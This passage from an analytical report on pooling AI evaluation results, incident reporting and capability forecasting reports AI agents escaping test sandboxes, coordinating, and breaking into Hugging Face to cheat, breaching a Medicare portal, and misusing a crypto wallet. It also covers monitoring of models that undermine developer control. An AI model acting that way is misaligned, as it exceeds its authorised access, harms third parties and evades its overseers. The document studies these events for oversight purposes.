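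*σ*√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

If five evaluators each have an error of 30% and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, their average has an error of 23%. Adding more evaluators of the same kind cannot bring it below 21%, because averaging does not remove the error they share. Similarly, if five people weigh a parcel on the same faulty scale, averaging their readings reduces the effect of their mistakes in reading the dial but does not correct the scale's error.

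| Correlation between errors | Five evaluators | Ten evaluators | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 16% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 22% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 27% | 27% | 27% |

Nobody has measured this correlation for AI evaluators, so 0.5 is only an illustration, but there are good reasons to expect it to be high. Evaluators often use the same public tests, similar supporting software and the same attack scenarios, so they can all fail to draw out the same ability. They may also have the same limited access, and so all miss the same problems. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier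 in development.

Adding one evaluator with a different method can therefore reduce the error more than adding many with the same one. In the example above, a sixth evaluator who used the shared methods would reduce the error from 23.2% to 22.9%. A sixth whose errors were unrelated to the others' would reduce it to 18.4%, if the first five's average counted for five-eighths of the result. Even an evaluator with an error of 45% would reduce it to 20.6% if its errors were unrelated, which is lower than any number of evaluators using the shared methods could achieve. This is a reason to welcome OpenAI's practice of letting outside laboratories test its models with their own methods.

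Common methods help evaluators make fewer careless errors and compare their results. But suppose a shared manual cut each evaluator's error from 30% to 20% and raised the correlation between their errors from 0.2 to 0.8. The error in the average of five evaluators' results would hardly change, rising from 18.0% to 18.3%.

Averaging is the wrong method for some errors. Failing to draw out a model's full ability always makes the model look weaker than it is. If five teams get success rates of 20%, 25%, 30%, 30% and 60% on the same task, the average is 33%, but someone who uses the fifth team's approach can get 60%. Unless that team was lucky or made a mistake, the highest score is the one that matters for safety.

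These percentages are also not comparable with the ranges in the threshold experiments. Hurlstone and colleagues told players that the threshold was definitely between $108 and $132. With a typical error of 23%, the true value can be more than 23% away, and it will be about a third of the time if errors follow a bell curve. The standard deviation of the players' range was only 5.8% of its midpoint, so "plus or minus 10%" in the experiment meant less uncertainty than a typical error of 10%.

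More importantly, the experimenters' range described the threshold, whereas AI evaluators mostly measure the models. Suppose the error in measuring a model's capability is 30%, and the error in guessing the danger threshold is 50% on the same scale and unrelated to the first. The error in the gap between the model's capability and the threshold is then √(30² + 50²), or 58%. Using five evaluators instead of one reduces it to 55%. Experts could also pool their guesses about the threshold, but those guesses would probably be highly correlated because so few studies address the question.

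### Joint tests by government institutes

The main group of governments working on AI testing is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The United Kingdom coordinates the network in 2026, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

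The network has run three joint testing exercises. The first, in November 2024, tested an open model from Meta on general knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. The second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, published in July 2025, covered AI agents, which can plan and use tools to carry out tasks. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the topics tested as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

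The third exercise came closest to testing dangerous capabilities, but AISI says its goal was to advance the science of agent evaluations and build common best practices. So the network mostly pools knowledge of methods, and its exercises don't give members a combined estimate of how dangerous any leading model is. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, is the only member missing from the participant lists for the second and third exercises.

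In July 2026, members met in Seoul and completed the network's first guidance document, which is for outside evaluators. It covers choosing a test, drawing out a model's ability, keeping records and making results comparable, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Agreeing on these is worthwhile because, without a common way of reporting choices such as computing time, nobody can tell whether the model or the test has changed. But the guidance will also make evaluators more alike, so their errors will be more correlated. A sensible compromise would be to standardise how evaluators report their tests and leave them free to design the tests differently.

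France's institute has suggested that evaluators with limited resources should first ask what decision a test will inform and what result would change it. This would also help with pooling, since a government that receives another country's score can do little with it if neither government has decided what score would be worrying.

### Tests that cross company lines

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models, and they published their findings in August. Each used tests it had built for its own systems, and each relaxed some of its safeguards so that the other's tests would run properly. VentureBeat reported that models trained to reason step by step generally resisted attempts to talk them out of their safety rules, and that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing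 results in which a rival's model did better than its own.

Anthropic argued for such exchanges because designing these scenarios involves too many choices for any single team to explore. Two companies that build their tests separately are likely to overlook different things, which is the practical case for low correlation. However, the exchange was limited as a source of warnings. It mostly tested how models behave, such as whether they deceive or flatter users, and did not show how close they were to dangerous abilities. The models were also already public, so any warning would have come after release.

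The Frontier Model Forum is a more regular channel between companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. A shared warning would need information much like the last of these. But the exchanges are private, so outsiders cannot tell how often members share such findings or whether anyone has changed a decision because of them. Developers outside the forum, including the leading Chinese ones, don't receive the information.

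METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the best example of pooling so far. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access to their most capable internal models. This included the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. METR used the access to assess the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would act against their developers' intentions. It first wrote private reports, then a public one with the companies' approval. The companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions from the public report, except where the report notes otherwise.

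Under this arrangement, the companies did not have to reveal their secrets to one another, and METR could test the models while they were still internal and judge all four companies by the same standard. But any blind spot METR has affects its judgment of all four. A second team repeating the exercise with its own methods would probably add more than METR repeating it with four more companies.

### Evaluators inside the companies

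In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that both companies and four others signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

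Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes the results. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive information but cannot veto its conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

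The first important result came three weeks after the announcement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research and development. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

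So rivals and governments received a judgement about danger without most of the reasons for it. That is still much better than nothing, especially because METR had the right to tell readers how far its findings depended on the missing material. But METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot check which is right. They also cannot tell how much weight to give a second evaluator's agreement, because if both evaluators relied on the same hidden data, their agreement is only slightly stronger evidence than one report.

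OpenAI chose four organisations for its programme, which it announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November. Their tasks and terms differ:

- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months to examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It will publish two reports.
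- **METR** will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and plans to test the company's monitoring.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit laboratory, has six weeks from early December to check whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve training, and will publish some of what it learns.

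Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought that Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. He welcomed the programme overall but pointed out that it fell short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

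In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the limits would matter in practice. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read its internal messages. She argued that evaluators learn from employees what their evaluations have missed. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

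The terms for publication are more generous than those for access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Transluce has similar rights to explain the effect of missing material and will report which access requests OpenAI refused.

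But Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. These are often the company's most advanced models, so testing them would give the earliest warning. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which may be able to act on them, but other developers may learn nothing until OpenAI releases the model. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish. Such a delay is standard for software flaws, where publishing early helps attackers. It makes less sense for a finding that models in general are close to a dangerous ability, because other developers may need to act on that immediately.

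Most of this embedded work concerns whether models misbehave and whether anyone would notice. It can still help locate danger, since an AI system that might escape human control becomes dangerous sooner if monitoring is weak. It is of little use for assessing the risk of biological weapons, which depends more on the model's ability and the user's skill. Having evaluators present may also help cooperation whatever they find, because buyers in Stangenberg and Xu's experiment cooperated more when they could see that their partner had also bought information.

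### What governments share

Britain has been unusually open with its results. AISI's reports on hacking give success rates, costs, the weaknesses of the tests and sometimes a judgement about danger, such as its support for OpenAI's Critical rating. Anyone can read these reports, including governments that have no agreement with Britain.

The United States shares less. In late 2024, its institute and Britain's jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published results on biology, hacking and software development. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025 and promised to keep promoting rigorous measurement. It would also "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026). A government can do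 both, but results that show how far ahead its companies are have strategic value, so it may not want to share them.

In the European Union, developers that signed a 2025 code of practice send the AI Office a report on the risks of each of their most advanced models, including how they tested it. The office could compare reports from several companies, but other developers don't see the full reports.

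In July 2025, China's government called for countries to share information about AI safety risks and threats. But no arrangement comparable to the network gives Western governments Chinese developers' own safety results, or gives China's government those of Western developers. Outsiders can still learn a good deal because many Chinese companies release their models' weights, so anyone can test them, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. Companies sometimes volunteer their own assessments too. DeepSeek said that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. However, testing a released model cannot show what a company has in development, and the same is true when Chinese researchers test American models that they can use only through a website.

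On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. It hopes to use the position to secure a "Manchester Compact", which would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). Independent checks would produce results worth pooling, but a country could promise to check models without promising to share the results with other countries.

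The G20 is a promising place to try this because both the United States and China belong to it. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both countries. Getting both to take part may be hard, since Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes their positions as moving apart.

| Arrangement | What it reveals | Who sees it |
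|---|---|---|
| Government network's joint tests | Mostly methods, with some scores | Public |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 exchange | Methods and results of tests of behaviour | Public |
| Frontier Model Forum | Weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities | Member companies |
| METR's four-company pilot | Judgements about misbehaving agents | Companies first, then the public |
| METR at Anthropic | Judgements about risk, without most of the key evidence | Public |
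| Apollo, METR and Transluce at OpenAI | Judgements about models' behaviour and the company's safeguards | Public after redaction, with Transluce's full findings going to a board committee |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Findings that help to correct training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers |
| AISI's own tests | Scores, methods and some judgements about danger | Public |
| EU code of practice | Scores, methods and judgements about danger | AI Office |
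| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Incidents, and perhaps the results of independent checks | Undecided |

### Secrecy, antitrust law and hazardous details

Companies have legitimate reasons for keeping some results secret. A detailed account of how a model became better at research could help rivals do the same, and those rivals might be less careful. Letting an evaluator see the evidence and publish a judgement is a reasonable answer, but it works only if readers trust the evaluator. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. The companies could also send the unredacted reports to a government institute, which could check whether evaluators at different companies were relying on the same evidence.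 Companies may resist this if they expect the government to use the reports to regulate them.

The antitrust risk comes mainly from what developers do with the results. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to fix prices or restrict supply. Telling a rival how a model did on a biology test does neither, and American courts usually judge exchanges of information case by case. But a warning from shared results is supposed to produce joint restraint, and if three developers respond to one by agreeing to hold back their next models for two months, a court might see an agreement to restrict supply.

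An outside body could collect the results, and each company could decide separately what to do. This is safer legally, but it leaves each developer unsure what the others will do. Another answer is a legal exemption like the one the US Congress granted in 2015 to companies that exchange information about cyber threats. Congress could do the same for dangerous AI capabilities. An exemption that covered only test results would be easier to defend than one that covered joint delays, but it would do less to help developers delay together. A government could avoid the difficulty by ordering the delay itself.

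Hazardous details are the hardest to share widely, because a good biology test may contain questions and answers that would help someone make a weapon, and a report on how evaluators got past a model's safeguards shows others how to do the same. In February 2026 the government network was still undecided about what evaluators should share. According to AISI, Canada's institute has since argued for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would publish a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous data and ways around safeguards. Withholding the questions also prevents developers from training on them and making later scores meaningless.

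Publishing only a test's purpose and method protects the public but makes mistakes harder to find. Readers probably won't notice if the answer key is wrong or the questions miss an important step in making a weapon. Institutes could exchange the full tests privately, as long as each also kept some tests of its own. If they all used the same tests, one leak could spoil the tests for everyone, and if one institute failed to detect a dangerous model, the others would too.

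## What incident reports reveal about the threshold

Developers and governments can also study incidents and near misses to learn where AI becomes dangerous. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or takes a serious action that nobody authorised. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. OpenAI's agents caused a series of both in 2026, so we can check how much these events revealed and how quickly.

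### How one incident changes an estimate

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its agents are prone to escaping from test environments. If they are, one test run in 100 ends in an escape, and if they aren't, one in 10,000 does. Over 50 runs, the chance of at least one escape is 40% if the agents are prone to it and 0.5% if they aren't. If there is at least one escape, the company should raise its estimate from 10% to 90%. If there are none, it should lower its estimate only to 6%.

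These numbers are invented, but with rare events it is typical that one incident can overturn a belief that years of safe operation would barely strengthen.

Incident reports usually come later than test results. A developer can test a model before anyone uses it, but an incident happens only once the model is running with some access to real systems. Someone then has to notice the incident and report it, and by then the next model may be nearly finished.

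An incident also provides little evidence about catastrophe. If a model breaks into a company, the capability level needed to do that is no higher than the model's own, but the danger threshold could still be far above it. With no past AI catastrophes to count, anyone estimating the risk from near misses has to guess how often a near miss turns into a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 near misses would be 18% if 1 in 100 turned into one, but 0.02% if 1 in 100,000 did.

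### What a quiet record can rule out

If each deployment has a probability *p* of a serious incident, the chance of no incidents in *n* independent deployments is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians often treat a rate as ruled out if it would produce no incidents less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. So after 300 deployments without a serious incident, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the next 300 deployments would produce three serious incidents on average.

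The rule assumes that the company notices every incident. If it notices only some, the rate that it can't rule out is higher:

| Deployments with no known incident | Company notices all incidents | Notices half | Notices one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

It also assumes that the deployments are independent, but 300 customers using the same model are exposed to the same flaws. A new tool or an unusual kind of task could cause problems for many of them at once, even after a long period without any.

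The biggest difficulty is that a new model may not be comparable to the old one. If a company decides that 300 deployments of the old model provide only as much evidence as 30 of the new one, it can't rule out an incident rate of about 10%. People looking for the danger threshold want to know about models more capable than any before them, so their evidence always comes from weaker systems.

### Who must report what

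Three sets of rules cover incidents at the leading developers, though one of them was not yet in force in early December 2026.

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
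| EU AI Act and its code of practice | AI Office | 5 days for serious security breaches, 15 for serious harm to health | Yes |

In California, developers must report "critical safety incidents". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), these include harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that causes death or injury. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report cases where a model deceives them to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

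New York uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Developers there must report when the incident happened, why it qualifies and whether it involved a model they were using internally. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the shorter deadline.

The EU AI Act itself requires reports of serious incidents without undue delay. The deadlines in the table come from the voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed.

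These rules are much better suited to recording disasters than to warning of them. Most of the near misses that would be most useful for locating danger fall outside the rules because they cause no deaths or billion-dollar property damage. The deadlines in California and Europe also start when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report.

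Rivals learn little from the reports that developers do file. In California, the public can't obtain them through records requests, and the versions sent to legislators and the governor may leave out trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). The Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary, but the first isn't due until January 1, 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

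### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model, with some safeguards turned off. Agents running on these models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, hoping to find help with cheating on the test. METR and the safety group Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents in separate environments had been exchanging messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

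The investigators estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Still, although this model never completed AISI's Zero Energy range, it took part in a successful attack on a real company, partly by repeating what other agents had worked out. A model's failure on a hard test is therefore weak evidence that it is safe to run alongside stronger ones. OpenAI (2026) also concluded that the abilities AISI had measured in simulations apply in real settings.

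The break-in also raised doubts about the tests. The agents had a general way to cheat on them within four hours, so anyone who relied on the scores alone might have misjudged what the models could do.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident reveals how many earlier signs the company had:

- **Around May 26**, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to.
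- **On June 27**, a security alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were doing similar things. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **On July 5**, another alert led them to an internal system that agents had taken over. OpenAI shut the system down, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.
- **On July 8**, agents reached the internet again, and between July 11 and 13 they compromised parts of Hugging Face.

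Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack publicly, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20 and announced this the next day. A team at OpenAI had first seen the behaviour eight weeks earlier, and the company has acknowledged that some of the early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

No outsider has publicly judged how well OpenAI handled those signs. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour but not the company's safeguards or its own investigation, and nearly all their data came from July 7 to 13.

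### The Medicare portal and the list of 19

On June 19, about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to reconstruct what followed. The agent retrieved some non-public data while researching medical spending. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

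OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of agent runs. The company emailed the Australian agency responsible for Medicare 29 days later, on September 10. It used an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody there read the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

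OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year, but the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026). Some employees said they had known for weeks. OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, as a question for research publications, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the incident didn't fit the EU code's categories of security breach and serious harm.

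On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports. By mid-October its list had 19 cases, which Forlini (2026) reviewed in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission. In another, a model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it.

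| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 16, from Hugging Face |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September |
| German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Weeks before the press report | September, from Reuters |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | June 26 | September | October |

OpenAI's technical report attributes the Hugging Face attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including test tasks that were impossible to complete. The list makes this explanation less convincing, because it includes an agent that broke into a government system while looking up medical spending, not while taking a hacking test. The evidence of the May and June cases was in OpenAI's own logs, and if OpenAI had found them as they happened, it would have had strong evidence of a general problem before its agents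 reached Hugging Face.

The list can't show how often such incidents happen, because its length depends on how hard OpenAI looked. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic had disclosed four incidents of its own by September. OpenAI's 19 incidents and Anthropic's four don't show that Anthropic's models behave better, since the two companies may have searched different amounts of activity and counted different things.

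### Whether incidents persuade people

Many people expect incidents to persuade sceptics who aren't convinced by test scores. A sceptic can always object that a simulated network had no defenders or that real attackers would be less successful. These objections don't apply to the incident at Hugging Face, a real company whose security team was watching.

The events of 2026 partly support this view. OpenAI cut off its models' access to the live internet during training and testing, extended its monitoring and paused some of its training. Australia set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and plans a dedicated AI safety law for 2027. The government already had reasons to want the law, and the breach added to them. Fortune's *Expressed my disappointment* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also complained that OpenAI had taken too long to tell his government.

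There is less evidence that the incidents changed rival developers' plans. Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were pressing OpenAI for details within days of its announcement. They could hardly have adjusted their plans without knowing what had gone wrong, and OpenAI did not release its full technical report until weeks later.

The opposing view is that companies explain incidents away or hide them. The weeks before the Hugging Face attack are good evidence that they explain them away. OpenAI's staff saw real misbehaviour three times, and each time the company treated it as a fault to fix or a quirk of a test. The company was probably not acting in bad faith, since a near miss can mean either that the safeguards are failing or that they caught the problem in time.

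Some explanations for incidents are correct. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same hacking test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. So the incident is better evidence about models inside a laboratory than about the ones the public can use.

In the wiki case, OpenAI changed its disclosure practice after Reuters published the story, although people inside the company had known about the incident for weeks. Publicity seems to have influenced the change more than the incident itself did. If so, incidents will be a poor shared warning as long as developers decide which ones become public.

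Even an honest developer can report only the incidents it catches. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public database, includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its instructions and was deceptive. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent that succeeded in erasing the evidence would be unlikely to appear in the database.

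The Decoder reports that METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation. This would help most with misbehaving agents, which seem to cause many small problems before they cause a large one. With biological weapons, there may be no such warnings. An amateur who fails to make a pathogen with a model's help may leave no trace that anyone would report, and the first widely noticed incident could be an outbreak.

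## Forecasting when a capability will arrive

Incidents can come too late to serve as warnings, and developers can only test models that already exist. A forecast can give people time to prepare safeguards before anyone builds the dangerous model. But forecasting has a source of error that testing doesn't, because forecasters can be wrong about how fast models improve as well as about what current models can do.

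### The time horizon and its trend

The best-known forecasts extrapolate METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and hacking, and records how long the work takes. Models attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve to their results. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person 12 hours, though the model usually works much faster.

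If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, the curve that METR (2026) uses is equivalent to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

where *β* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, the 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes. An attacker who can try many times may not need even 50% reliability, while a company that wants AI to run its research probably needs much more than 80%.

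From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. By February 2026, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 4.0 months (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 4.9), according to the blog AGI Progress Journal. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with a task set that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

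The trend is more certain than any single measurement. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of four months, that interval covers nearly 15 months of progress. METR had too few hard tasks to determine where the model would start to fail. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate to just over seven hours. The newsletter Understanding AI warned that the apparent acceleration early in the year might be a statistical artefact. That explanation now looks less likely, because the trend has continued on the longer tasks.

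The trend also mostly covers work that a computer can check. METR asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A time horizon for software tasks does not show when an amateur could make a pathogen.

### Scaling trends, panels and tournaments

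Forecasters can also relate a capability to something easier to predict, such as the computing power used in training. Companies order chips well in advance, so outsiders can estimate how large the next models will be. But forecasters can mistake one unusually large training run for a lasting acceleration.

Expert panels and forecasting tournaments both ask people for probabilities, and tournaments also score the answers once the outcome is known. Both can cover questions with no trend to extrapolate, such as whether a government will intervene. Tournament scores show who has forecast well in the past, but a forecast about 2030 can't be scored in time to help anyone prepare.

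### Converting months into capability

If a capability doubles every *D* months, a forecast that is wrong by *e* months is wrong about the level of capability by a factor of 2^(*e*/*D*). For example, if the doubling time is four months, a six-month error in the forecast is an error in capability by a factor of 2.8.

| Error in timing | Doubling every 2 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
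| 1 month | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 64 | 8 | 3.3 |

If a capability doubles every four months, a forecast must get the timing right to within about 17 days to predict its level within 10%. Hardly any forecasts of AI progress are that accurate.

These factors describe task length, and danger may not grow in proportion to it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. So a factor of 2.8 may be a much larger change in capability at some task lengths than at others.

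### How recent forecasts turned out

In March 2025, METR extended the seven-month doubling trend and expected that in under five years, agents would do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. About 20 months later, models could complete week-long tasks half the time. The forecast was right, but a company that had planned on having five years would have been badly unprepared.

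A more exact test starts from GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from there, the best model would have reached about 10 hours by November 2026. It actually reached roughly 40 hours, a level the trend would not have reached until January 2028.

The forecast was therefore too low by a factor of four in November 2026. But if progress continues at the current 3.6-month doubling time, models in January 2028 will be at about 15 times the level a developer had prepared for. The *D* in the formula has to be the actual doubling time over the period of the error, which forecasters don't know in advance.

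Other forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that forecasters published in April 2025, predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, by that August. The best score was about 75%, as Aaron Staley pointed out in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025). Another commenter noted that the scenario's fastest curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February, reached a little over one hour.

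*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that looked too low within two months. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra expected a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. After Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours.

| Forecast | Made | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
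| 10 hours by November 2026, on the seven-month trend | Starting from August 2025 | About 40 hours | Too low |
| 85% on SWE-bench by August 2025 | April 2025 | About 75% | Too high |
| 24 hours by the end of 2026 | January 2026 | About 40 hours in November | Too low |
| Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | March 2026 | About 40 hours in November | Too high so far |

The January forecast was only about three months too slow, since going from 24 hours to 40 takes less than one doubling. The March forecast is harder to judge because METR has changed its tasks since then.

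Forecasters also underestimated how much AI would speed up its own development. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI progress in 2026 to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast as before. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, which Mowshowitz puts several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. That scenario therefore overestimated how quickly test scores would rise in 2025 but underestimated how much progress would accelerate in 2026. A handful of prominent forecasts can't establish a general bias, but assuming steady progress would have been the worse mistake in 2026.

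### METR's evidence of acceleration

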